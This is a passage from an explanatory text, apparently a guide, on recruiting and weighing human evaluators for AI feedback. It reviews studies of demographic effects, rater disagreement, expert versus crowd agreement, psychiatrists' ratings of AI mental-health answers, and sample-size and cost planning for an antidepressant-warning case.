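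Dividing the 104 evaluators by background leaves small groups. On any one conversation, comparing the 25 White evaluators with the 21 Asian evaluators could reliably detect only a gap of about 40 percentage points or more. Averages over all 350 conversations are more precise.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who chose their own topics, held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models and scored the answers. The researchers designed two of the samples to match the British and American censuses, but everyone spoke English, and the whole group skews White, Western and educated.

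Letting people choose their own topics shows what they want to talk about, but it makes groups harder to compare. For example, women and non-binary people raised gender issues more often than men did, so a gap in average scores could come from the topic. Model rankings also differed between groups. One model fell seven places among people in Asia, and another rose seven places among people in Africa. But rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied, so part of the difference is probably due to chance.

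PluriHarms avoids the topic problem because its 100 American evaluators all rated the same 150 prompts. Li and colleagues also recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures for each person.

The largest collection is Meta's Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each country, asking them to choose between answers that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. In every country the typical person scored near the middle, but many people scored towards each end. Some of that spread is noise, because each person's score is based on only about seven choices per dimension.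 Still, nationality alone is a weak predictor of which answer someone will want.

A team that recruits religious evaluators but shows them only secular answers won't learn what those evaluators would have preferred. When the survey researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

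### Which judgments shift

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. Their results overlap only partly with those from PluriHarms:

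| Background | PluriHarms (harmfulness of prompts) | Ali and colleagues (answers about gender) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men gave lower ratings | Men saw less toxicity and stereotyping |
| Politics | Liberals gave lower ratings | Conservatives saw more emotional awareness and sensitivity |
| Ethnicity | No clear effect on its own | Black participants saw more emotional awareness and sensitivity than White participants |
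| Age | Not among the strongest effects | People aged 51–60 found answers less helpful than people under 31 did |
| Education | More educated people gave lower ratings | Not tested |
| Experience | People who had met more abuse online gave higher ratings | Not tested |
| Country | United States only | No significant difference between the two countries |

Evaluators' backgrounds have modest effects on their ratings. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers "18% less toxic" than women did, but the figure is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. In PluriHarms, prompt features explained 27% of the variation in ratings, and evaluators' traits explained 2.3%.

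Even 2.3% may be too high. The model behind it included a baseline for each prompt but not for each person, so it treated one person's 150 ratings as if they came from different people. With 13 traits and only 100 people, the traits would appear to explain about 13% of the differences between people's average ratings by chance alone. That is 2% of all variation if those differences make up 15% of it. The individual PluriHarms effects therefore need confirmation in a larger sample. The gender effect is the best supported, since men also gave lower ratings in the other study, which did account for repeated ratings by the same person.

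Background seems to matter most when the content concerns the evaluator's own group. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which LGBTQ evaluators differed most from others on homophobic content. Gaps on political questions can be much larger than any in the table. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians, who split 49% to 48% between keeping the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and treating everyone equally. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

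Not every disagreement within a country is cultural, though. In their own study, Chua and colleagues had three Malaysians judge each of three AI answers to 107 local prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer. The researchers attribute this to coexisting cultural and historical perspectives. But people accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%, so the 79% doesn't by itself support their explanation. The study does show that making people pick one answer hides others they would accept.

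### Group averages and individual predictions

Two groups' average ratings can differ reliably even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their rating. Suppose 1,000 people in group X give a prompt an average harm rating of 55, 1,000 people in group Y give it an average of 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 25. The gap of 5 is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

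Yet group membership explains only 1% of the variation in these ratings, so guessing someone's rating from their group would be barely more accurate than guessing the overall average. A randomly chosen member of X gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of Y about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

The gap could still matter, because a small difference in average ratings can reverse the decision in a borderline case. If the team blocks any prompt with an average rating above 52, it would block this one with a panel drawn from X and allow it with a panel drawn from Y.

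Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographic details help predict individual judgments. They combined five datasets (including DICES) in which 2,614 people had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a language model to predict each person's judgment from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, ethnicity and education, or the text plus the person's ID number.

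When the model already had other labels from the same people, demographic details improved its predictions, but each person's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID gave no substantial gain. Demographics hardly improved predictions for people who were new to the model.

Most of the improvement came from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared, because their demographic details worked as an ID number. Predictions improved little for people with common combinations. All the evaluators were in the United States, and the safety data came from only 104 people, which is few for learning demographic patterns. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite one study in which demographics predicted better than IDs. Their result doesn't show that groups judge alike, since a difference as small as the one between X and Y would barely improve predictions.

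People's past judgments are a better guide to their views than their demographic profile. In PluriHarms, GPT-4.1's predictions of people's ratings of new prompts were off by 25 points on average when it was given the group's average ratings of 100 other prompts, and by 20 points when it was given the person's own ratings. A team that wants a model to suit individual users should therefore ask them about a few cases rather than infer their views from demographics.

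### Training models on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues then tested whether evaluators' backgrounds change the model trained on their judgments. They trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mainly by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then rated the toxicity of each trained model's answers from 0 to 1 and marked whether each answer showed emotional awareness.

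Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are small but statistically significant. Training on a group's ratings of one quality had no detectable effect on scores for the other.

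Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than White participants did, and the two groups may look for different things. GPT-4o-mini's scores may simply reflect a standard closer to that of the White participants, so this result doesn't establish a ranking of the groups. The researchers checked the scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but they didn't ask members of each group whether they preferred the model trained on their own group's ratings.

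The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. All these figures are changes in toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage could come from having more data, since each answer had about three ratings and keeping them all gives the model about three times as many as keeping one per answer. Keeping only the answers with unanimous ratings leaves very little data, because ratings varied on about 85% of answers.

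Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both produce one rating per answer, and averaging still did clearly better. Three people using a five-point scale often produce no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why the majority rating did barely better than one person's.

A finer scale also helped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. However, all the evaluators used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral ratings to make the two-point version. The experiment shows that discarding detail weakens the training signal, but people who see only two options might answer differently.

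The training method mattered most. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, which rewards a model for answers that score above the average of its own attempts, cut it by only 0.020. DPO on toxicity ratings alone cut it by 0.243, so adding the second goal reduced the improvement by about a third. On this evidence, a team that changes its evaluators and its training method at the same time could easily credit the wrong change for the result.

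### When groups understand the question differently

Evaluators who seem to have different values may instead be interpreting a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one evaluator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Survey researchers call this problem measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different groups. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem.

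Suppose groups X and Y both score an answer 8 out of 10 for information and 4 for emotional support. X takes "helpful" to mean mostly informative, so its helpfulness ratings are roughly 0.7 × information + 0.2 × support. In Y, the weights are 0.3 and 0.6. X will rate the answer about 6.4 for helpfulness and Y about 4.8, even though they agree on how much information and support it provides.

A team can look for this in three ways:

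- Ask a few people from each group to explain their ratings aloud, or to say what a harmful answer would be. Twenty conversations are often enough to expose a difference in meaning, though not to measure it.
- Have everyone rate the components as well as the overall quality, then estimate the weights separately for each group, as in the example. Cross-group factor analysis is a more general version, which checks whether the same ratings go together in each group.
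- Test for differential item functioning. The team matches people from the two groups who gave similar ratings to the other cases, then compares them on the case in question. If matched people still differ, something about that case works differently in the two groups. This test misses a difference in meaning that affects every case equally.

If the tests find a problem, the team should replace the vague word with a specific one and ask new people from both groups. If the gap between the groups disappears, it was at least partly about what the word meant. But the groups may still disagree about whether an assistant should put information or comfort first. The team should ask about that difference in values directly.

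### Whom to ask

A representative sample makes sense when a rule will affect the general public, because the team can say whose opinion the result reflects. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by having random panels from PRISM pick their favourite model, then checking how well it suited everyone else. Panels of 100 did better than smaller ones, and all-male panels served the American population less well than representative panels.

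An average can hide a minority's interests. In the American data, panels of 100 White people did better for the population as a whole than representative panels, but worse for people who were not White. No model suited most people. Even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four.

For the antidepressant question, the team could ask people who have taken the drugs. They know what withdrawal or a dismissive doctor is like, while others have to imagine it. But people with bad experiences may be more likely to volunteer, so the panel could overstate how often things go wrong.

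A trained in-house team is best at applying an existing policy, since its members can learn the details and discuss doubtful cases, but it may mistake its own standards for everyone's. In DICES, in-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of the other evaluators on 34% of conversations. The experts judged 30% of all conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and only 4% safe when the majority judged them unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues note that these experts also write the guidelines for evaluators, so anything they overlook could be missing from both the rules and the labels.

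The team could also choose a panel for its stated viewpoint, such as people who put patients' autonomy first, and compare it with a panel that puts medical supervision first. This makes the values behind each set of judgments explicit. The team should choose members by their beliefs, because demographic traits are a poor substitute. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within groups such as liberals, conservatives, men and women was low, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.33 to 0.44. Whoever defines the viewpoint and selects the panel still has a great deal of influence, and the results don't measure how many people share the view.

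### A sampling plan for the antidepressant question

Suppose the team wants to know whether people who have taken antidepressants are more likely than others to prefer answer B, the one with the withdrawal warning. For two groups of n people with opinions split fairly evenly, the smallest gap it has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

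| People per group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

The team settles on 400 people who have taken an antidepressant in the past five years and 400 who never have. It recruits both groups to the same quotas for age, gender and education, so that a difference in their judgments is less likely to come from one of these traits. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits for inattention or rushed answers, so the team should recruit about 1,070 people to end up with 800.

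Each person compares two answers in ten versions of the case, with different drugs, lengths of treatment and reasons for avoiding the doctor. Two versions appear twice, to measure how consistently each person chooses. DICES evaluators took a median of two minutes per conversation, so the session should last about 25 minutes. Paying all 1,070 recruits $15 an hour, the rate Li and colleagues paid, would cost about $6,700 before platform fees.

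Using ten versions makes the overall comparison more precise. If the correlation between one person's choices in different versions is 0.2, the team can detect a gap of about 5 points in the average preference for B. On any single version, the smallest gap it can detect is still 10 points, or 13 if it uses a stricter significance level of 0.5%, as it should when running ten separate tests. The sample is too small for finer questions, such as whether the gap between the two groups is wider among women than among men. The team could detect that difference on a single version only if it were at least about 20 points.

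The team should decide in advance how large a gap would change its rule. A 3-point gap on one version would have a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +10 points, so it wouldn't show that the groups agree.

The team also needs to weight the results before reporting what the public thinks, because people who have taken antidepressants make up half the sample. Suppose 70% of them prefer B, compared with 58% of the others. The unweighted figure is 64%, but if people who have taken antidepressants are 15% of the population, the weighted figure is about 60%. The team should publish each group's results alongside the weighted figure, since that figure mostly reflects people who have never had to stop taking the drug.

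## Deciding whether to use experts

People who have stopped taking an antidepressant can report what it was like, but they can't necessarily tell whether an answer correctly describes the risk of stopping. A psychiatrist or pharmacist can judge that better but charges far more. The extra cost makes sense if experts are right more often than other people or agree more closely with each other, which depends heavily on the question.

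### Questions that experts can check

Experts agree almost perfectly on facts they can verify. For *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three raters from the relevant field marked each piece of work against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a calculated value fell within a set tolerance. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. An automated grader matched the raters 96.2% of the time, so a team may need experts more to write such criteria than to apply them.

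*MKA* had no lay raters to compare with its experts. The main reason to use experts on such questions is that they are more likely to be right. Someone who can't read code can't tell whether a program has a security flaw, and someone who doesn't know two drugs interact won't notice that an answer fails to mention it. They have to guess, or go by how convincing the answer sounds.

A team can sometimes replace one expert with many laypeople, but only if each layperson is right more often than not. If their errors are independent, a majority vote gives the following accuracy:

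| One layperson | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

An expert who is right 85% of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of five laypeople who are each right 70% of the time, or of 25 who are each right 60% of the time. If each layperson is right only 45% of the time, no number of them can replace the expert, because adding people makes the majority less accurate. This can easily happen with hard technical cases, where the wrong answer may look more thorough than the right one.

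Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy even on checkable questions. The Greek teachers described earlier could have worked out the fair grade by counting, but they gave grades well below it after seeing a wrong suggestion.

### Specialists and crowd workers on the same texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a small, direct comparison of experts with other people. The experts were five political scientists who specialise in the subjects of two earlier studies, one on climate security and one on fiscal policy. They labelled 20 texts per study, using the same instructions as three doctoral students, a group of crowd workers and 13 language models. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least.

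| Agreement within each group | Easy texts | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |

On easy texts, the specialists agreed far more than the crowd workers did. On hard texts, this advantage disappeared, and 60% agreement is not far above the 50% that coin tosses would produce. The models' figures differ between easy and hard texts by design, because texts counted as hard when the models disagreed on them. With only 20 hard texts and five specialists, the gap between 60% and 66% means little. But the results give no evidence that knowing the subject makes people agree on texts that the instructions don't clearly cover.

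Better instructions did help in another of the replicated studies. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the doctoral students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The students were the researchers themselves, applying rules they had written to texts they had already seen, so other people would probably improve less. Still, rewriting the instructions costs much less than hiring specialists, so a team should try it first.

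A group of carefully screened crowd workers can also come close to an expert's verdicts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German TikTok comments and asked whether each expressed hostility towards immigrants. The question is hard because a comment can attack immigration policy without attacking immigrants. Six crowd workers passed a qualification test, and between three and six of them judged each comment in the test set. An expert then judged 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' verdicts.

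The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of comments (a kappa of 0.73) and disagreed on the other 14. When the crowd was unanimous, the expert agreed 96.3% of the time, so at least ten of the 14 disagreements were on comments that had split the crowd. The expert's average kappa with individual crowd workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between crowd workers. Agreement among crowd workers ranged from 56–69% on the most contested topics to over 90% on the clearest.

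For this task, a majority of screened crowd workers is a reasonable substitute for the expert on most comments. But one expert can't show whether experts agree, and nobody established who was right about the 14 disputed comments. The form of the question mattered here too. In a pilot with a single overall question, Fleiss' kappa was 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, and alpha in the later rounds was 0.43–0.49.

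### Consistent experts, but whose standard?

Experts have a clearer advantage in judging empathy, though with a complication. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts and a group of crowd workers assessed 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used 21 questions from four rating schemes, both existing and new.

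The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. Between experts and the crowd, it was 0.33 in the study's results table but 0.20 in its discussion. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one set of conversations, at least one crowd worker described the response as validating or understanding in 48% of the cases that the experts considered dismissive. Crowd workers in another set received an hour of training but still didn't reach the experts' level of agreement.

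The experts agreed with one another more on qualities that were easier to see in the response. Their median kappa was 0.77 for whether a response gave practical advice, 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experience, and 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of that experience. Evaluators can find advice or a question in the text, but they have to infer understanding.

However, the people who had asked for support agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. On six qualities that they had rated themselves, their median kappa was 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that the support seekers and the crowd may both simply have been generous, which would make their ratings similar even if neither group judged empathy well.

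Even so, the result shows why a team has to decide what it is measuring before it hires anyone. Experts are the better choice for judging whether a response follows the principles of supportive communication. If the team wants to know whether users feel understood, it should ask users, because the experts' closer agreement with each other doesn't show how users feel.

### Borderline diagnoses and professional work

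Medical experts have long disagreed, often about borderline cases, which remain difficult even for experts in pathology and psychiatry. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% for atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. They also cite field trials of a psychiatric diagnostic manual. Reliability was very good for some of the 23 diagnoses, but kappa for major depression was only 0.28, even though clinicians had a structured list of criteria.

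Professionals who judge complete pieces of work agree with each other about as often as the evaluators in early RLHF projects did. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and journalism. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared AI-made and human-made results without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and the professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

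That figure gives partial credit for ties. With H₁ and H₂ as two graders' verdicts, where 1 means the AI's work was better, 0 means the human's was better and 0.5 means a tie, the formula is:

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader calls a tie and the other prefers the AI's work, they count as half in agreement. Graders choosing at random among the three verdicts would reach 56% agreement on this measure, so 70.8% is modest. Agreement was highest for the weakest AI models, because their work was easier to tell from a professional's. Experts are therefore likely to agree less about whose work is better as models improve, even though their judgment will be needed more.

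Overall quality is harder still to score. For *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 "skills", which are packages of instructions for AI agents that do medical research. Their ICC was 0.300, with a confidence interval from 0.080 to 0.490. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, and they put only 28 of the 75 skills in the same category. They had no shared reference examples. Agreement in *MKA* was 99.8%, and the difference probably comes more from the questions than from the experts' ability, since *MKA* asked about specific facts and *MedSkillAudit* asked for a judgment of a whole piece of work.

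Experts also change their minds. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and market size. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The study doesn't report how many scores this covers, but there may have been as few as eight, because the published shares (37.5%, 37.5% and 25%) are all multiples of one eighth.

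Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then gave these to a small language model used to predict each expert's scores. The criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. However, the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same text. Either way, a team can't safely assume that applying an expert's stated criteria would reproduce their verdicts.

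### Three psychiatrists

The most detailed study of expert disagreement about AI answers comes from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four AI models. The prompts were invented and covered problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together practising with the rubric and discussing differences. Each then rated every answer for eight qualities on a five-point scale:

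| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
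| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and every ICC for a single psychiatrist was well below that. Even for correctness, which seems factual, differences between the answers accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

Despite these figures, the psychiatrists' ratings were on average only about half a point from the mean of the three. The ICC is low partly because the answers received similar scores.

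Disagreement was greater on some dangerous topics, but not by much. The average distance from the mean was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD, about 0.14 points, was statistically significant. Jafari and colleagues stress that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most, but in their results the average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

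The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer explained the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8, and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. In interviews after the ratings, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

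This accounts for the negative alpha. Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a constant difference in standards can also make alpha negative. Suppose one person gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, so neither ranks any answer above another. Their ratings of the same answer always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection differ only half the time. Alpha is then about −1.

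The interviews showed three outlooks. A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass harmless answers even if they did little good. B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed safe but cold answers because the user might close the chat. C emphasised culture and circumstances, since an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another. All three outlooks are recognisable ways of practising psychiatry, and an average of the three raters' scores may not match what any of the raters believes.

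These outlooks may explain only some of the ratings. The link is convincing for boundaries, because C's rule predicts C's scores. But Jafari and colleagues also say that C saw the answers as the most harmful, and that depends on whether a high score means more harm or less. C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, averaging above 4.7. According to the study's methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but its results section treats a higher score as more harmful. If the methods section is right, C considered the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did, and so was not uniformly strict.

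Nobody rated an answer twice, so the study can't separate lasting disagreement from occasion noise either. Jafari and colleagues describe the study as proof that such disagreement can exist, and say researchers need to replicate it with other panels before drawing broader conclusions.

They also argue that further training or discussion couldn't resolve the disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to give up their clinical philosophy. For boundaries, this is only partly true, because the disagreement mixes a factual question with a policy question. Almost anyone could consistently judge whether an answer says that it comes from an AI and not a professional, but whether it should have to say so is a matter of policy. If the team separated the two questions and settled the policy, the psychiatrists could probably apply it with little disagreement. The decision wouldn't show that either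 A or C was right, so the team would still need to record that the two disagreed.

### Why other studies of clinicians found more agreement

A yes-or-no verdict hides many of the differences that a five-point scale reveals, which may explain why OpenAI's figure of 71–77% agreement among mental health experts seems to contradict these results. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in conversations about serious mental health situations, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed on whether an answer was desirable. If one clinician would rate an answer 4 out of 5 and another would rate it 5, both will probably call it desirable.

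The percentages also include agreement by chance. An agreement of 74% corresponds to a kappa of 0.48 if clinicians call half of all answers desirable, but only 0.19 if they call 80% desirable. OpenAI doesn't report this share and describes the reliability as fair, so its clinicians may not have agreed much more than the three psychiatrists did.

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't always help. If the psychiatrists had counted a boundaries rating of 3 or more as a pass and anything lower as a fail, A would have passed every answer and C would have failed at least 92% of them. In such a case, the wording of the standard matters more than the number of points on the scale.

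HealthBench's results also seem to suggest the opposite, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. The form of the question again partly explains this, since HealthBench's narrow yes-or-no criteria left less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for empathy.

The panels also differed in size and makeup. HealthBench drew its verdicts from 186 physicians, so a few people with unusual standards hardly affected the total. Jafari and colleagues used three psychiatrists, so one such person would have supplied a third of the evidence. They also chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical approach and the patients they treat, which made contrasting outlooks more likely than picking three at random.

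Most importantly, the 2.4% of variance explained by physician identity reflects only differences in overall leniency. Suppose two physicians each mark 77% of cases as met, but choose those cases independently. Physician identity would explain none of the variance, because their averages are equal, yet they would disagree on about 35% of cases. The low figure therefore doesn't show that physicians agree on what makes a good answer.

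### Does moral expertise help?

Some hard cases depend on a moral question, such as whether an assistant should help someone who wants to avoid their doctor. A team might consider asking moral philosophers, who have spent years on such questions. Researchers have no answer key to test them against, but can check whether irrelevant details sway philosophers less than they sway other people.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order in which philosophers and two comparison groups read moral puzzles. One was the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing the death of one. People who read about pushing a man into the vehicle's path before they read about diverting it towards him were more likely to judge the two acts morally equal. The order affected philosophers about as much as the others. It also affected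 which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is a concern for a team that plans to show ethicists examples and then ask them for rules.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or known too little about these particular puzzles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both possibilities in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

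This study also tested framing. Participants read that a disease is expected to kill 800 people, then choose between two programmes. One saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same outcomes by how many people will die. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

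Philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The instructions to reflect didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the puzzles, said they already had a stable opinion or considered themselves experts on the issues.

A later study is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The framings affected both groups overall, and the somewhat larger effect on laypeople could have been due to chance. The "saved or die" framing clearly affected the philosophers. But they seemed to resist a simpler one, in which a question about the same action mentioned either the five swimmers it would save or the fisherman it would kill.

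Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a real advantage. The evidence is weak, because a significant effect in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. In the discussion below their article, one commenter accepts that the result wouldn't survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Another questions whether the laypeople made a mistake, since the wording might have led them to think about what the person intended.

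These studies use short, artificial puzzles with closely balanced options, so they don't show that philosophers have nothing to offer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention research in which philosophers did better than others on arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. Philosophers may well be good at spotting that two rules conflict or that an argument proves too much, and a team can use that skill when it drafts a rule. But the team should randomise the order of the cases and test the wording for philosophers as it would for anyone else, and it has no good reason to give their verdicts extra weight.

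### When to pay for experts, and how many

A pilot can show what experts would add. The team gives the same cases to several experts and several laypeople, including some cases with known answers and some repeated cases. With 100 known answers, the standard error of one person's accuracy is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large gap. The team should look at each question separately, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, because experts may agree about one quality of an answer but not another.

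| Result of the pilot | What experts add | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts match known answers more often than a lay majority does | Accuracy | Use two experts per case, and a third if they disagree |
| Experts agree more closely than laypeople, even after the team clarifies the question | Consistency | Average enough experts to reach the reliability needed |
| Each expert is consistent, but they disagree with each other for stated reasons | A dispute about principles | Recruit experts with different outlooks and keep their verdicts separate |
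| Experts do no better than laypeople | Little | Spend the money on a better question or more evaluators |

Using two or three experts per case usually improves accuracy a lot. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, calling in a third to break the tie whenever the first two disagree gives 94% accuracy. The first two disagree on about a quarter of cases, so each case needs 2.3 experts on average. The gain is smaller if the experts share a mistaken belief.

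The number of experts needed for consistency depends on the ICC. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes four experts if the ICC for one expert is 0.5, and 11 if it is 0.27, the psychiatrists' figure for all qualities together. For the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries, it would take 42. The team should change the question in that case, because even 42 psychiatrists would only give a precise average of incompatible standards.

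When experts disagree on principle, the team first needs enough of them to find out what the main positions are. If a given share of experts hold a view, the chance that a randomly chosen panel of n includes none of them is:

chance of missing the view = (1 − share)ⁿ

If a quarter of a profession holds a view, a panel of three experts has a 42% chance of including no one who holds it. With eleven experts, the chance falls to 4%. Estimating how common the view is takes far more experts, since even 100 would leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

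Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their outlook before they rate anything, so that each rating carries a label such as "safety first". A crisis hotline could then rely on ratings from clinicians whose outlook suits its callers. A general chatbot has no single type of user, so its developers can't choose an outlook that way. The researchers also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review, although caution has a drawback if someone in distress gets only a bare referral.

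The antidepressant case requires different people for different questions. Two clinicians or pharmacists can check whether answer B describes withdrawal accurately. People who have taken the drugs can say whether answer A feels dismissive. Whether the assistant should give the warning to someone who is avoiding their doctor is a policy question. Clinicians can predict what might happen either way, but they don't learn from their training how to weigh a patient's independence against the risk.

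Dividing the work like this also saves money. Suppose a clinician costs $100 an hour, a layperson costs $15, and each judgment takes three minutes. Sending each of 1,000 cases to an average of 2.3 clinicians would cost about $11,500. Having five laypeople judge every case would cost $3,750, and sending the 200 cases that depend on a medical fact to clinicians would add about $2,300. The team should also send the clinicians a random sample of the cases on which the laypeople agreed, because laypeople may not realise that a case depends on a medical fact.

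## Checking for judgments that are agreed but wrong

Experts may agree more than laypeople, but any group can agree because everyone makes the same mistake. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried out 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts on 90 students. Only 19% answered the hardest question correctly. Two students picked at random would agree on that question about 69% of the time, and 95% of those agreements would be on the wrong answer. The 69% rate is close to the agreement rates in early RLHF projects.

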